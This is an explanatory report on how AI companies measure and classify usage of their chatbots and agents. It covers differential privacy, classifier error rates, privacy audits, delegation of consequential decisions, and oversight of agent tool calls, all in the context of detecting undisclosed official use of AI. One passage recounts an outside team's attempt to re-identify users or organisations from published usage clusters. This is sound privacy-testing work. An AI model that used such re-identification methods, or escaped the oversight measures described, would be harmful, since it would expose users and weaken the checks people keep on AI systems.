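OpenAI also adds random noise to its counts before publishing them, to achieve differential privacy. This is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can depend on any one record. Take two datasets, D and D′, that are identical except that one contains an extra message. A publishing procedure M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set S of possible results,

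P[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × P[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

A small ε means the results look almost the same with or without the message. δ allows for a tiny probability that the limit set by ε fails. OpenAI sets ε at 2 and δ at one divided by the number of messages the sampled users sent in the period. Since e² is about 7.4, including the message can make any result at most about 7.4 times as likely. Someone who thought there was a 1% chance that a particular message was in the data could, after seeing the results, raise that estimate to about 7% at most.

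The published figures need more noise when one message could change them more, or when ε is smaller. In OpenAI's case, a message can count towards at most 21 breakdowns, with a weight of at most 1.5 in each, so its maximum combined effect is 1.5 × √21, or about 6.9.

This guarantee covers single messages. For a deployer with *k* messages in the data, the general bound loosens from e^ε to e^(kε). With ten messages, that is a factor of about 485 million, which offers no practical protection. In practice, sampling protects the ministry much more than the noise does. The United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* gives the scale of the traffic in its title. At that volume, a monthly sample of 100,000 includes about one message in 750,000. If officials sent 10,000 messages a month from consumer accounts, the chance of at least one being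 sampled would be slightly more than 1%.

Anthropic says it does not use differential privacy because its clusters come with written descriptions, and noise is harder to add to text than to counts. In 2025, researchers at Google proposed a way around this problem with a design called Urania. It forms clusters with a differentially private algorithm, extracts keywords from each cluster under the same kind of guarantee, and has a model write the description from the keywords alone, so the guarantee extends to the text. Any scheme of this kind is still least accurate for rare uses, because noise of 50 either way barely alters a count of 50,000 but makes a count of 40 meaningless.

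### How often the labels are right

Anthropic's researchers tested their pipeline in 2024, before releasing results from it. They compared 200 conversations with Claude's summaries and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. They also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that, on average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there. Many of these mismatches were minor, such as a stock analysis filed under business case studies.

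Anthropic tested the whole pipeline on 19,476 invented chats with known topics, in 15 languages. The pipeline put 94% of them under the right one of 20 headings, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a similar set about harmful subjects, accuracy was 84%. Real conversations are probably harder to classify, because Claude wrote the invented chats as well as sorting them, and each was based on a single topic. In May 2026 Anthropic estimated that roughly 10% of conversations on Claude.ai span several topics, and each of these still gets only one description. If an official spends an hour on emails and then asks for a ruling on one claim, the conversation may be recorded only as help with emails.

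All these figures describe how well Claude identifies topics. In its August 2026 guidance, Anthropic warns researchers not to cite them in support of clusters about Claude's behaviour or the user's emotions, because the 2024 tests did not cover such judgements. The 2024 paper did test Claude's ratings, from 1 to 5, of how concerning a conversation was, and these had a correlation of 0.84 with human ratings. But neither the 3% nor the 0.84 measures how well Claude judges whether a user kept control of a decision or handed it over.

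Other researchers have measured how the difficulty varies with the question. They mostly report Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for agreement by chance. Two people who each answer "yes" for 10% of conversations would agree 82% of the time if they answered at random. If they actually agree 91% of the time, κ is 0.5, because 91% is halfway between 82% and 100%.

OpenAI checked its classifiers on 149 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats that users agreed to share. Thoughtful Technologist reports how much its human judges agreed. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of chats from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan with the same title as OpenAI's paper, tested a model against one of its authors on 194 conversations. *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* (2026) gave the model a summary of all of a user's conversations before asking which area of life one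 of them belonged to. Like OpenAI, Microsoft's *Working with AI* (2025) used O*NET activities, and it had three human annotators. For *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), two researchers and a model judged whether each of 300 WildChat conversations had completed the user's task.

| Question | Raters | κ | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work, coursework or personal? | One person and a model | 0.82 | *How People Use ChatGPT* (four countries) |
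| Which area of life? | Human consensus and a model | 0.74 | *How Early Adopters Used Generative AI Worldwide* |
| Which work activity is the user's goal? | Pairs of people | 0.41 to 0.58 | *Working with AI* |
| Which work activity is the user's goal? | Each person and a model | 0.35 to 0.44 | *Working with AI* |
| Which topic? | People, in OpenAI's tests | 0.46 | Thoughtful Technologist |
| Did the chat complete the task? | Two people | 0.25 | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |
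| Did the chat complete the task? | Each person and a model | 0.12 and 0.29 | *Adopt ≠ Adapt* |
| How good was the interaction? | People, in OpenAI's tests | 0.13 | Thoughtful Technologist |

The studies used different samples and different numbers of categories, so small gaps between rows mean little, but the drop from the top row to the bottom is large. People and models agree fairly well on what a conversation is about, but people barely agree with each other on how it went. A better model can't fix that disagreement, because there is no settled human answer for it to match. In *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, the model mostly detected whether the user had a concrete task that *could* be completed.

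Even good classifiers make errors that skew results in one direction. In the four-country study, the most common error was labeling a personal chat as work, often because the user had used professional language. This happened in 15 of the 194 cases and would inflate any estimate of AI use at work.

WildChat is poorly suited to testing classifiers for official uses of AI. When Anthropic ran its pipeline on the collection, a large share of the chats were requests for prompts for Midjourney, an image generator. OpenAI has suggested on its alignment blog that people who agree to share their chats may leave out sensitive uses, and that habits have changed since WildChat's conversations took place. In Anthropic's 2026 pilot, the outside researchers tried their questions on WildChat first, and some that had worked well there produced misleading categories on real Claude conversations.

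### Questions that assume their answer

The wording of an analyst's question can also produce findings that the conversations don't support. Anthropic's guidance gives the example of asking for each user's attitude to running. Claude will supply one for every conversation, and might conclude that someone who wanted book recommendations dislikes running because reading is sedentary. Similarly, if an analyst asks what went wrong in each conversation and doesn't allow "nothing" as an answer, Claude will report a problem in every one.

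The descriptions also tend to exaggerate. Anthropic's prompts encourage Claude to name harmful content plainly, and Claude is already inclined to find fault. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice" and agreement with the user as "uncritical sycophancy".

Someone looking for concealed delegation could easily write a question that presupposes it. Asking "How does the user hand the decision over to Claude?" would turn up handovers everywhere, even in chats about dinner. It would be safer to ask whether the user wants Claude to determine the outcome of an official case about another person, and to allow "no" and "unclear" as answers. Anthropic suggests either allowing such answers or using a separate classifier to select relevant conversations before clustering them.

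### Counting something rare

Even a well-worded question with an accurate classifier can give a poor estimate if the use in question is rare. Suppose that in 0.5% of conversations an official asks the model to decide a case. The classifier catches 90% of these (its sensitivity) and correctly clears 99% of all other conversations (its specificity). In a sample of 100,000:

- 500 conversations are real cases, and the classifier flags 450 of them.
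- 99,500 are something else, and it wrongly flags 995 of them.

The classifier flags 1,445 conversations, so the measured rate is 1.45%, nearly three times the true rate. It is right about only 450 of them, or 31%.

Analysts who know the classifier's error rates can work back to the truth. If *m* is the measured rate, the true rate *p* is

p = (m + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

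In this example, the correction gives (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89 = 0.005, or 0.5%. It recovers the right total but does not show which conversations were flagged correctly.

The estimate also depends on knowing the specificity precisely. If the true figure were 98.6% instead of 99%, the same measured rate would imply that only 0.05% of conversations were real cases. At 99.4%, it would imply 0.95%. To measure specificity to within a tenth of a percentage point, people would have to label about 38,000 unrelated conversations by hand. OpenAI's validation set had 149. Even if all 149 were unrelated and a classifier flagged none of them, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 2%, which is enough to account for every flagged conversation in the example.

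Trends are somewhat more reliable, as long as the classifier stays the same. If the true rate doubled to 1%, the measured rate would rise from 1.45% to 1.89%, which understates the growth but shows the right direction. But providers often replace their models, and Anthropic said in 2024 that it planned to keep updating its tool to the latest Claude. A replacement with a specificity of 98.5% would raise the measured rate from 1.45% to 1.94% even if officials' behavior hadn't changed.

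A second classifier could check the conversations that the first one flagged. If its errors were as rare as the first one's and independent of them, it would flag 405 of the 450 real cases and only about 10 of the 995 false ones. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, since a conversation misclassified with one prompt will often be misclassified with another, particularly if both use the same model. The surest check would be for somebody to read a few hundred flagged chats, but these systems are meant to avoid that.

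### Why the totals cannot name the ministry

Anthropic requires each cluster to contain a minimum number of accounts as well as conversations. If Anthropic extended its published research to business customers, and the ministry's case software sent 10,000 disability files through a single account, the nearly identical requests would probably form a tight cluster. Anthropic's tool would then remove that cluster because it contained only one account. The heavier and more uniform a single deployer's use is, the more likely it is to form a cluster that the tool removes. Anthropic acknowledges that the tool is no use for finding rare behaviour, even when the consequences are serious.

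Even with lower minimums, naming the ministry would break Anthropic's rules. The company's published threat model lists harms that its releases must not cause. One of the four harms is "linking an identifiable organization to a non-public activity". Anthropic calls this a matter of commercial confidentiality and gives the example of a company's unannounced product plans. But the wording also covers a ministry that quietly lets Claude decide benefit claims, and the threat model makes no exception for activities that the public has a right to know about.

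Anthropic expressly does not count it as a privacy harm if the data reveal something about a large anonymous group, or something unflattering about how people use Claude. It could therefore report that accounts at many unnamed public bodies are used to ask Claude to rule on individual cases. Broken down by country, such a figure might contradict a government's AI register without exposing any one office. It would help people who want to know how much official judgement is moving to AI systems, but it would not tell an applicant what happened to her own claim.

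Anthropic can look more closely when it enforces its usage policies. For that it uses a separate version of the tool, which skips the minimum group sizes, covers some API traffic, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. By 2024 this version had helped Anthropic find networks of automated accounts producing spam for search engines, and customers who were reselling access to Claude. For research, Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?* rules out analysing "any specific individual or customer's behavior". So Anthropic could probably find the ministry's pattern of use, but it has promised not to look for it in its research.

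### Testing the privacy protections

The protections seem to work well for the people they cover. In a 2024 test on 5,000 conversations, an automated checker found information that could identify a person or a specific small group in about 10% of the raw chats, about 1.5% of Claude's summaries of them, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The checker was also a version of Claude, though it had scored 98% on a test set of 1,237 examples.

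For the 2026 pilot, Anthropic gave an outside team, the AI Security and Privacy Lab at Imperial College London, two weeks to try to identify a user or cause any of the other listed harms. The team received the threat model, all the clusters Anthropic was about to publish and $1,000 of Claude credits, with an offer of more. Anthropic's standard was the "motivated intruder" of British data protection guidance, a competent person who will use any public source to identify someone. Anthropic assumed that this person would also have the most capable AI models.

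The Imperial team did not identify anyone and found no breach of the threat model, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project with high confidence. The project's software sends Claude the same distinctive text for every user, and some of that phrasing had survived in the cluster's description. Anthropic did not count this as a breach because the link pointed to a tool, not to any person or organisation using it.

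The pilot contained no data from Team, Enterprise or API customers, so the audit hardly tested whether outsiders could recognise an organisation. The one weakness the team found, that descriptions can carry over distinctive phrasing, could also help detect AI use. If dozens of public bodies bought the ministry's case software, and Anthropic included their traffic in its research, the template's wording might appear in a description and show that a product sold as drafting support was prompting Claude to answer "grant" or "refuse". Anthropic plans to close this gap by changing how Claude writes the descriptions, so that they carry over less distinctive phrasing, and by substantially raising the minimum number of users per cluster. More offices would then have to use Claude in the same way before the practice could appear in a published category.

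## What samples of chat conversations show

The Social and Language Technologies (SALT) Lab at Stanford University was one of three outside groups that studied Claude conversations in spring 2026. Captain Compliance's *Inside 750,000 Claude Conversations* reports that the lab's sample was 249,834 chats from individual accounts, all from April and May. According to Anthropic, people delegated consequential tasks to Claude in over half of them, whereas earlier research had suggested that people mostly keep such tasks for themselves and give AI work they won't have to answer for. The person still set the direction in nearly three-quarters of the conversations, while Claude assisted.

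### Consequential tasks and who directs them

Anthropic explains "consequential" as work that "affects others or is hard to undo". Either condition is enough, so the category is very wide. It includes an email to a landlord, a lesson plan or a eulogy, because each affects someone else. A ruling on a disability claim would meet both conditions, but it would be counted with a great many ordinary tasks. The finding is therefore good evidence that people use chatbots for more than trivia, but much weaker evidence about who makes important decisions. People were most likely to bring consequential work to Claude when they wanted professional guidance, particularly on legal or financial questions, and many of them were presumably deciding something about their own lives.

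The two headline shares also don't show how often Claude took the lead on consequential work. If the person set the direction in 74% of conversations, the share in which someone gave Claude the lead on a consequential task could be anywhere from zero to 26%. It would be roughly 13% if who took the lead was unrelated to whether the task was consequential.

Even a user who directs the work can leave a decision to the AI. An official who pastes in a disability file and asks "does this applicant qualify?" has chosen the task, supplied the material and framed the question, so a classifier could reasonably label her as in charge. SALT found that users usually adapted Claude's output instead of using it verbatim, which is better evidence against rubber-stamping. But a classifier can detect an edit only if the user requests it in the chat or pastes the new version back. SALT also found that people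 who directed the work varied in how much of Claude's output they understood.

Friction was also common, and often useful, because people who noticed that Claude had misread a request clarified it and got a better result. Arguing with Claude about a file shows that an official is at least reading its answers.

Before SALT received its results, Anthropic redacted or removed categories covering 4.28% of the lab's conversations. This could change either headline share by only a few percentage points. Errors in Claude's labelling could have a larger effect, because people, too, might disagree about what counts as "consequential" or "set the direction".

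### Asking and doing on ChatGPT

OpenAI's figures cover far more people but say less about what is at stake. *How People Use ChatGPT*, the 2025 paper by OpenAI's economists and the Harvard economist David Deming, followed the consumer product from its launch in November 2022 to July 2025. Messages unrelated to work grew from 53% of the total to more than 70%. OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT*, a summary of the same study of 1.5 million conversations, gives these shares:

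| Type of message | Share of consumer messages, 2025 study |
|---|---|
| Asking | 49% |
| Doing | 40% |
| Expressing (neither asking nor doing) | 11% |
| Work-related, of any type | about 30% |

A drop in work's share of messages from 47% to 30% still means more work messages if total traffic grew by more than about 57%. Traffic grew faster than that, and the paper reports steady growth in work messages. Someone who looked only at the share could wrongly conclude that AI is taking on less of people's jobs.

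OpenAI's *Signals individual data* continues the series, with the 2025 shares as the baseline. The October 2026 update covers July 2024 to September 2026. It divides work messages into asking, doing and expressing, and compares subscription plans by how likely a message is to be about work. OpenAI warns that Signals probably underrepresents business use because it leaves out enterprise accounts and Codex, the company's coding agent.

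Consumer accounts are useful for finding undisclosed use because an employer can usually inspect the accounts it pays for, but not an employee's own. If 30% of the 2.5 billion daily messages that the United Nations University cites are for work, people send about 750 million work messages a day from accounts they generally manage themselves. Many of these people are self-employed or have employers who know and don't object. Still, an official who uses AI without telling her ministry is more likely to appear in consumer account data than in the ministry's own records.

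OpenAI attributes much of ChatGPT's economic value to "decision support", and says that "asking" was growing and that users rated it highly. But "asking" includes requests for a train time as well as for a ruling. Anthropic sorts conversations by what Claude produced, which separates such requests somewhat better. In its June 2026 data, work conversations most often produced documents and reports (20%), then explanations (9%) and email drafts (7%). Personal conversations produced explanations (25%) and recommendations (22%). On this evidence, people ask for written material at work and for advice at home, although a report can easily contain a recommendation that someone else will follow.

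### Voters who ask for help

Voting is a consequential decision that people make in private and don't have to explain. Anthropic's *Preparing for the 2026 US midterms* (2026) analysed 250,000 conversations from one week before the November elections. In the United States, 5.75% of conversations touched on politics, public policy or social issues, and 0.51% were specifically about elections or voting. Requests for advice on whom or what to vote for made up about 0.01%.

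In a sample of that size, 0.01% is at most 25 conversations, and sampling variation alone could have made the count 15 or 35. A classifier that wrongly flagged one chat in 10,000 could also have produced the whole figure. The figure therefore supports little more than the conclusion that such conversations are rare.

It was also an average over a week when most people weren't yet voting. Anthropic's *Looking back on the 2026 midterms* (2026) reports that on Election Day, about 10% of US conversations on Claude.ai touched on politics and more than 5% were about elections or voting, ten times the earlier share. Most people still wanted information, such as how to register or where a candidate stood, but in judicial races and ballot measures they were much more likely to ask Claude to help them weigh the options or decide. Few voters know the candidates or have read the text in those contests,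 so the low overall rate of such requests hides a greater reliance on Claude where people know less and are less able to judge its answer.

*Mapping America's Political Conversations with Claude*, published by the newsletter Free Systems, found a similar preference for information in Anthropic's public data from April and May. Nearly half of political conversations produced an explanation, and only 3% ended in advice or a recommendation. It put politics at about half a percent of US conversations, less than a tenth of Anthropic's October figure of 5.75%. Most of that gap probably comes from different definitions, since the public data count a conversation only under its main topic, while Anthropic's figure includes any conversation that touches on politics or social issues.

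The newsletter distinguishes information from advice, but one reader questioned how much the difference matters. The reader pointed out that people look up what they are unsure about, so an explanation they asked for may change their vote more than one they didn't ask for. A voter who asks Claude to summarise two candidates for judge, and knows nothing else about either, may base her vote on the summary.

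### How Anthropic found the scientists

Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) studied scientists, who have to account for their methods. It covered 207,049 research sessions between August 2 and September 30, 2026, all on individual plans. Of these, 128,914 came from Claude's chat interface and Cowork, Anthropic's product for office work, and 78,135 came from the programming agent Claude Code.

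Anthropic identified scientific research sessions by their content rather than from a list of scientists. As Park describes in *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, one classifier labelled each session as scientific research or not. A second assigned the session to a field, a subfield and one task from SciNet, a catalogue of 7,262 research tasks. The researchers kept only these labels, with no hypotheses or data from the sessions. They tested the sorting on 5,000 invented transcripts with known labels. The field was correct in 83% of cases and the task in 69%, though the task figure fell to 64% when they excluded transcripts that still contained the label's wording.

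The method identifies research from a session's content, so it can pick up scientists who have told nobody that they use AI. It may also pick up students and amateurs analysing data for themselves. The table compares the sessions with estimates of how researchers spend their research time, from Park and EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026).

| Activity | Share of research time | Share of sessions, Claude | Share of sessions, Claude Code |
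|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 27.6% | 33.7% | 48.1% |
| Writing and communication | 16.0% | 32.0% | 17.6% |
| Data gathering | 28.6% | 11.5% | 11.9% |
| Ideas and hypotheses | 7.1% | 4.2% | 2.1% |

Drafting manuscripts was the most common single task in both products, at 18.6% of Claude sessions and 11.1% of Claude Code sessions. Few sessions were labeled as work on ideas, although the 528 scientists in an accompanying survey ranked ideas first in importance to their results. The labels may undercount this use because each session gets only one. If a scientist asks for help with a regression and Claude suggests a better question along the way, the session probably counts as data analysis. Anthropic acknowledges this possibility. In a separate sample from Claude Science, a product made for researchers, the share for ideas was 8%.

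OpenAI instead selected the users first. *Science at the Frontier* (Liao, Shan and Chatterji, 2026) analysed more than half a million scientific messages from 1,819 scientists who had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. When exploring research directions, the scientists often asked ChatGPT to propose what to investigate. Once they had a specific question, they typically supplied the idea and asked ChatGPT to refine or evaluate it.

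The two studies are compatible. Few requests are about ideas, but one proposal that a scientist accepts can shape a year of work. A count of sessions gives that proposal the same weight as tidying a reference list, so an estimate of AI's influence on science based on such counts would give far too much weight to minor tasks.

Liao and colleagues also found that scientists followed up on about a third of requests by asking for clarification, checking or revision. They did so more often when a request needed greater expertise, which suggests that they were paying attention to the answers that most needed it. The other two-thirds of requests are harder to interpret, because a scientist who didn't follow up may have accepted the answer, checked it against her own data, or thrown it away.

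### Weekends, tax returns and primaries

These classifications can be checked against the timing of conversations, without reading any chats. Anthropic sampled conversations every day for the June 2026 edition of its Economic Index, a recurring report on how people use Claude; earlier editions used seven-day samples. The share of chat and Cowork conversations classified as personal rose from around 35% on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. Business correspondence had a slight peak between 10 and 11 a.m., and recipe requests were 2.3 times as frequent at 6 p.m. as on average.

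US tax returns were due on April 15. Tax-related conversations were eight times as common on April 14 as on an average day in May, stayed about as high on the 15th, and fell sharply on the 16th. No one had asked these users to report getting tax help.

The April 14 peak in chats labeled "tax" is decent evidence that the label mostly finds conversations about tax, because a classifier that mislabels the same share of chats every day would raise or lower every day's figure without creating a peak. The peak doesn't show what part AI played in the returns, since Claude may have worked out someone's deductions or told them how to ask for an extension.

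The Free Systems analysis used state primary elections in the same way. In eight states that voted in May, politics rose from about 0.4% of conversations in April to 0.5%, while its share barely changed in 22 states with later primaries. The analysis estimated that a primary raised the share of conversations about politics by about 20%. Only two of 210 topics rose more in the May states than politics did. Eight states is a small sample, and the real effect may be larger because Google searches about primaries had already begun to climb in those states in April.

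Timing could also help detect undeclared office use. Officials who rule on disability allowance claims mostly work on weekdays, while claimants can write to Claude at any hour. If requests to decide somebody else's claim clustered in working hours and disappeared on public holidays, they would probably come from workplaces. But those workplaces might not be the ministry, because lawyers and welfare advisers keep the same hours.

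### What users would have reported anyway

A survey could have produced many of these results. People know whether they use ChatGPT more at home or at work, and most scientists would readily say that they use Claude to analyse data. The weekday pattern was also predictable.

The students in the Middlebury experiment, however, underreported their use of AI for drafting. If scientists do the same, a survey would understate how often Claude drafts their manuscripts, the use a journal editor would most want to know about. A survey might also have missed SALT's main finding, because someone who asks Claude about the wording of a will probably thinks of it as a quick question and would not list it as a consequential task she had delegated.

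Surveys would probably have missed the political requests as well. Pollsters rarely ask about political uses of AI, according to Free Systems, and a voter who let a chatbot choose which judge to vote for might not want to admit it. Few people could remember a month later whether they had asked about taxes on the 14th or the 16th.

These studies did not compare people's chats with what the same people had told an employer, a journal or a public register. They show that consequential use is common in accounts that institutions don't control, but how much of it the users were concealing can only be inferred.

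### After the last reply

Anthropic's *AI fluency index* lists 24 behaviours that make for safe and effective work with AI. Anthropic could observe 11 of them in its sample of 9,830 conversations. The other 13 happen outside the chat, so chat logs don't record them. They include considering the consequences of sharing AI's output, and being honest about AI's role in the work, which is the most important behaviour for the question of undisclosed use.

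Chat logs seldom show whether the user followed the advice, although users occasionally return to write something like "I sent it, and she agreed". Researchers can ask users in a survey, provided that people remember and are willing to say.

A user's authority to make decisions is even harder to see. Anthropic infers occupations from the tasks in a conversation and says it can't conclusively identify users' jobs. Managers made up 23% of respondents in its linked survey, but management accounted for only 4% of sessions, which is consistent with managers using Claude mainly for other tasks. Someone with the power to hire people, refuse requests or sign agreements can therefore appear in the data as a person writing an email.

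Anthropic rates how much autonomy Claude had in each conversation on a scale from 1 to 5, but the rating does not measure how much depends on Claude's answer. Websites, games and presentations score high because Claude makes many choices in producing them. Calculations, translations and simple questions and answers score low. A request to answer "grant" or "refuse" would probably score near the bottom because it leaves Claude only two options, even if the answer determines whether an applicant can pay her rent.

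Each provider also sees only a person's use of its own models. Suppose the official asks ChatGPT whether to grant an allowance, gets a "no" with reasons, and then tells Claude to write a refusal on those grounds. In Anthropic's records, she would appear to have already made up her mind and to want help with the wording. OpenAI's records would show a question about eligibility, much like those that applicants ask. Neither company could tell from its own logs that one model had supplied the decision and another had written the letter.

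## What API, agent and enterprise records show

Requests that software sends to an AI model through an API (application programming interface) are a better place than personal chats to look for an organisation's routine decisions about applicants, customers or job candidates. An official who wants a chatbot's opinion on a disability claim has to paste in the file herself, so ten officials with their own accounts might ask Claude about a few dozen files a week. A ministry that wants an opinion on every claim buys or writes software that sends them all to the model.

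### What a request contains

An API request can include the customer's standing instructions, the question, earlier messages, and any files or data the model needs. It can also list tools, which are functions in other software that the model can request, such as one that looks up an applicant's past payments.

Customers need not state in a request what the answer is for or who will read it. They pay for each token, which averages about three-quarters of an English word. Appel, McCrory and colleagues point out in *The Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) that this gives customers an incentive to provide just enough context for the task. The ministry's template would work equally well without mentioning that an official is supposed to check the answer.

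Requests also carry no metadata linking them to earlier exchanges, so Anthropic's analysts can study only isolated pairs of prompt and response, according to *Economic primitives*, a later report in the same series (Anthropic, 2026). If the case software requests a recommendation in the morning and a matching refusal letter in the afternoon, the two would enter a sample as unrelated records.

### Automation and augmentation

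Anthropic published its first study of API traffic in September 2025. Appel and colleagues sampled a million prompt-and-response pairs from that August, drawn from customers who accounted for about half of first-party API usage. First-party usage excludes anything sent through a cloud reseller. Claude labelled each pair by how the person and the model divided the work.

*Automation* means that someone hands Claude a task and either gets it back with minimal discussion (directive use) or sends corrections as needed (feedback loops). *Augmentation* covers learning about a subject, working through a task with Claude, and asking it to check one's own work. In the API sample, 77% of use was automation, 12% was augmentation, and the rest fitted neither category. Chat conversations from the same month were 49% automation and 47% augmentation.

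The next sample, from November 2025, again contained a million API records and a million chats. Anthropic added several new measures, all of them Claude's own estimates.

| Measure, November 2025 | API | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Automation | about 75% | 45% |
| Directive use only | 64% | 32% |
| Work-related | 74% | 46% |
| Task completed successfully | 49% | 67% |
| Time a person would need without AI | 1.7 hours | 3.1 hours |

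Part of the gap in automation may come from the form of the records. A customer might argue with a company's support chatbot for twenty minutes, but the API sample would contain at most isolated exchanges, and a single exchange can easily look like a directive. Businesses do build software to hand over whole tasks, so a real difference is likely too, but the API records can't show how large it is.

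Small changes over time are even harder to interpret. Between August and November, automation in chat fell from 49% to 45%, but Anthropic had also changed the version of Claude that did the labelling. When Appel and colleagues labelled their August chats with an older version, automation came out at 45% instead of 49%. Changing the labelling model can therefore produce a drop of that size even if usage stays the same.

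*Learning curves* (Anthropic, 2026), which covers a week in February 2026, reported that automation had "decreased sharply" in API traffic. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had grown to a large share of the sample, and it splits each coding job into many small calls, which the analysts label as separate tasks. The drop therefore does not mean that businesses were taking work back from AI. PPC Land, a marketing trade publication, attributes it to a shift in how workflows are classified and notes that augmentation in chat rose only from 52% to 53%. Since the June 2026 edition, Anthropic has released API data as monthly totals, which makes it easier to follow a particular use over time, although the mix of products behind the traffic can still change.

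The tasks in API traffic may be more revealing than the overall share of automation. Software work dominates, but office and administrative tasks rose from about 10% of API records in August 2025 to 13% in November. In the August sample, 1.9% of records, or about 19,000 of the million, fell into a category for processing and evaluating business and recruitment data. Some of those records may contain a model's opinion of a job applicant, and others may only convert CVs into a standard format. In February, according to Anthropic, two kinds of workflow had at least doubled their share within three months: sales outreach, and trading and market operations, which included proposing specific investments.

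### How much the model decides for itself

A fully automated task may leave the model very little to decide. Anthropic's example is "Translate this paragraph into French", where the user hands over the whole job but the text largely determines the answer. Anthropic therefore rates autonomy separately, on its scale from 1 to 5. In the November data, API use was much more automated than chat, yet chat users gave Claude more autonomy on average. The ministry's requests would likewise count as fully automated but rate near the bottom for autonomy.

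In the June 2026 edition, autonomy averaged 0.37 points higher in Claude Code than in chat and Cowork. About two-thirds of the gap arose because people delegated more in Claude Code when producing the same kind of output, and the rest because they produced different things. When the output was a blog post or article, the typical chat or Cowork conversation had 13 rounds of back-and-forth, while the typical Claude Code session had a single human prompt.

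Claude Code sessions also ran on the most capable models far more often, but this explains only part of the difference. Among conversations that used the same mid-range model, Sonnet, Claude Code still scored 0.26 points higher. Anthropic concludes that the product probably matters more than the model. If so, a ministry could increase how much its officials delegate by buying different software, even if no official chose to delegate more.

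### A million tool calls

When an AI system also carries out a decision, its tool calls are the most direct evidence of its involvement. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from the public API. Claude scored each call for risk and autonomy on scales from 1 to 10 and judged whether a person seemed to be involved.

About 80% of the calls appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Almost half of the calls were for software engineering, and most of the rest were low-risk too.

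The 73% is probably too high. When Anthropic checked the labels by hand, Claude's "no person involved" labels were nearly always right, but it sometimes labeled a person as involved when none was. One cause was text that a person had written without directing the agent, such as a message the agent was moderating. A disability file is full of such text, including the applicant's own statement, so Claude could easily mislabel the applicant as a supervisor. The records can also miss human involvement, because a person may review the agent's work later, where the provider can't see it.

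The 0.8% figure offers limited reassurance. It represents about 8,000 actions in this sample, and it depends on what counts as irreversible. A classifier might treat a benefit refusal as reversible because the applicant can appeal, even if she loses her home in the meantime. The sampling also favours agents that make many calls. An agent that rejects a claim in a single step has one chance of being sampled, compared with 500 for an agent that edits a computer file 500 times.

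The ministry's case software might not appear in this study. If the software sends a file and the model returns the word "refuse" as ordinary text, the model has made no tool call. The software can then update the claim itself, without Anthropic recording the change.

Anthropic has fuller records for Claude Code because it makes the product and can link requests into whole sessions. New users let Claude act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, compared with more than 40% for users with 750 sessions of experience. The experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong.

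That reading is plausible for programmers, who can run the code and see whether it works. An official has no such test for a ruling on a disability claim, and checking the ruling properly may take as long as deciding the claim. If she stopped approving each answer, she might have little reason to step in later. Overseeing an agent is also becoming a larger part of programmers' jobs. In a later analysis of about 400,000 interactive sessions, Anthropic puts average use of Claude Code at 20 hours a week per user.

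### Accounts that employers buy

Employers also buy chat products for their staff, and the provider then knows which organisation an account belongs to and sometimes the employee's job title. *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) uses records from ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's product for large organisations. The researchers are OpenAI staff and two academics paid by the company. Software classified the messages, and no researcher read them. The researchers built four overlapping samples.

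| Sample | Size | Used to study |
|---|---|---|
| Organisations that adopted the product between January 2024 and March 2026 | Weekly totals for each organisation | Growth in use |
| Organisations with known industries and job titles | 1,764 organisations, 17.4 million messages | Which employees use it |
| Those that also had task labels | 973 organisations, 8.7 million messages | What they use it for |
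| US public companies matched to financial data | 417 companies | Company size and performance |

Output grew sevenfold between June 2025 and March 2026. It grew almost fourfold among organisations that had adopted the product by June 2025, so much of the increase came from existing customers.

Early-career staff sent ChatGPT eight or nine more messages a week than the average active user at the same organisation, while managers and executives sent fewer. Executives were relatively more likely to use it for legal and regulatory work or financial questions. A few messages may matter more than many others, as with the scientists' requests for ideas, and Chatterji and colleagues caution against treating message volume as a complete measure of economic importance.

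The study also shows that a provider can connect usage to a particular organisation. The researchers matched enterprise accounts to companies' stock-market listings, partly by using a language model. They published only aggregates, and drew a random sample of the matched companies to avoid revealing too much about OpenAI's business.

Microsoft's records are more informative about decisions. *AI in the Enterprise* (Counts, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied M365 Copilot Chat, the chat assistant in Microsoft's office software. It tracked changes over time using its largest dataset, 5.3 million prompts from June to September 2025. For a snapshot of February 2026, it classified what users wanted in 175,274 prompts and the work involved in 105,000 whole conversations. It excluded schools and universities, customers whose data must stay in the European Union, and AI features used directly inside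 documents and emails. Every published figure had to cover at least five users from five customers.

A language model labelled the user's goal and Copilot's action separately, using O*NET work activities. "Making Decisions and Solving Problems" was one of the most common user goals. It and "Getting Information" together made up more than a quarter of user goals, but they account for 6% of work in the US labour market. Copilot tended to advise, assist and supply information. This suggests advice is a normal part of office AI use, even at employers whose public statements describe AI as a drafting tool.

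The label is broad, though. It combines decisions with problem-solving, so a broken spreadsheet may count alongside a choice between two job candidates.

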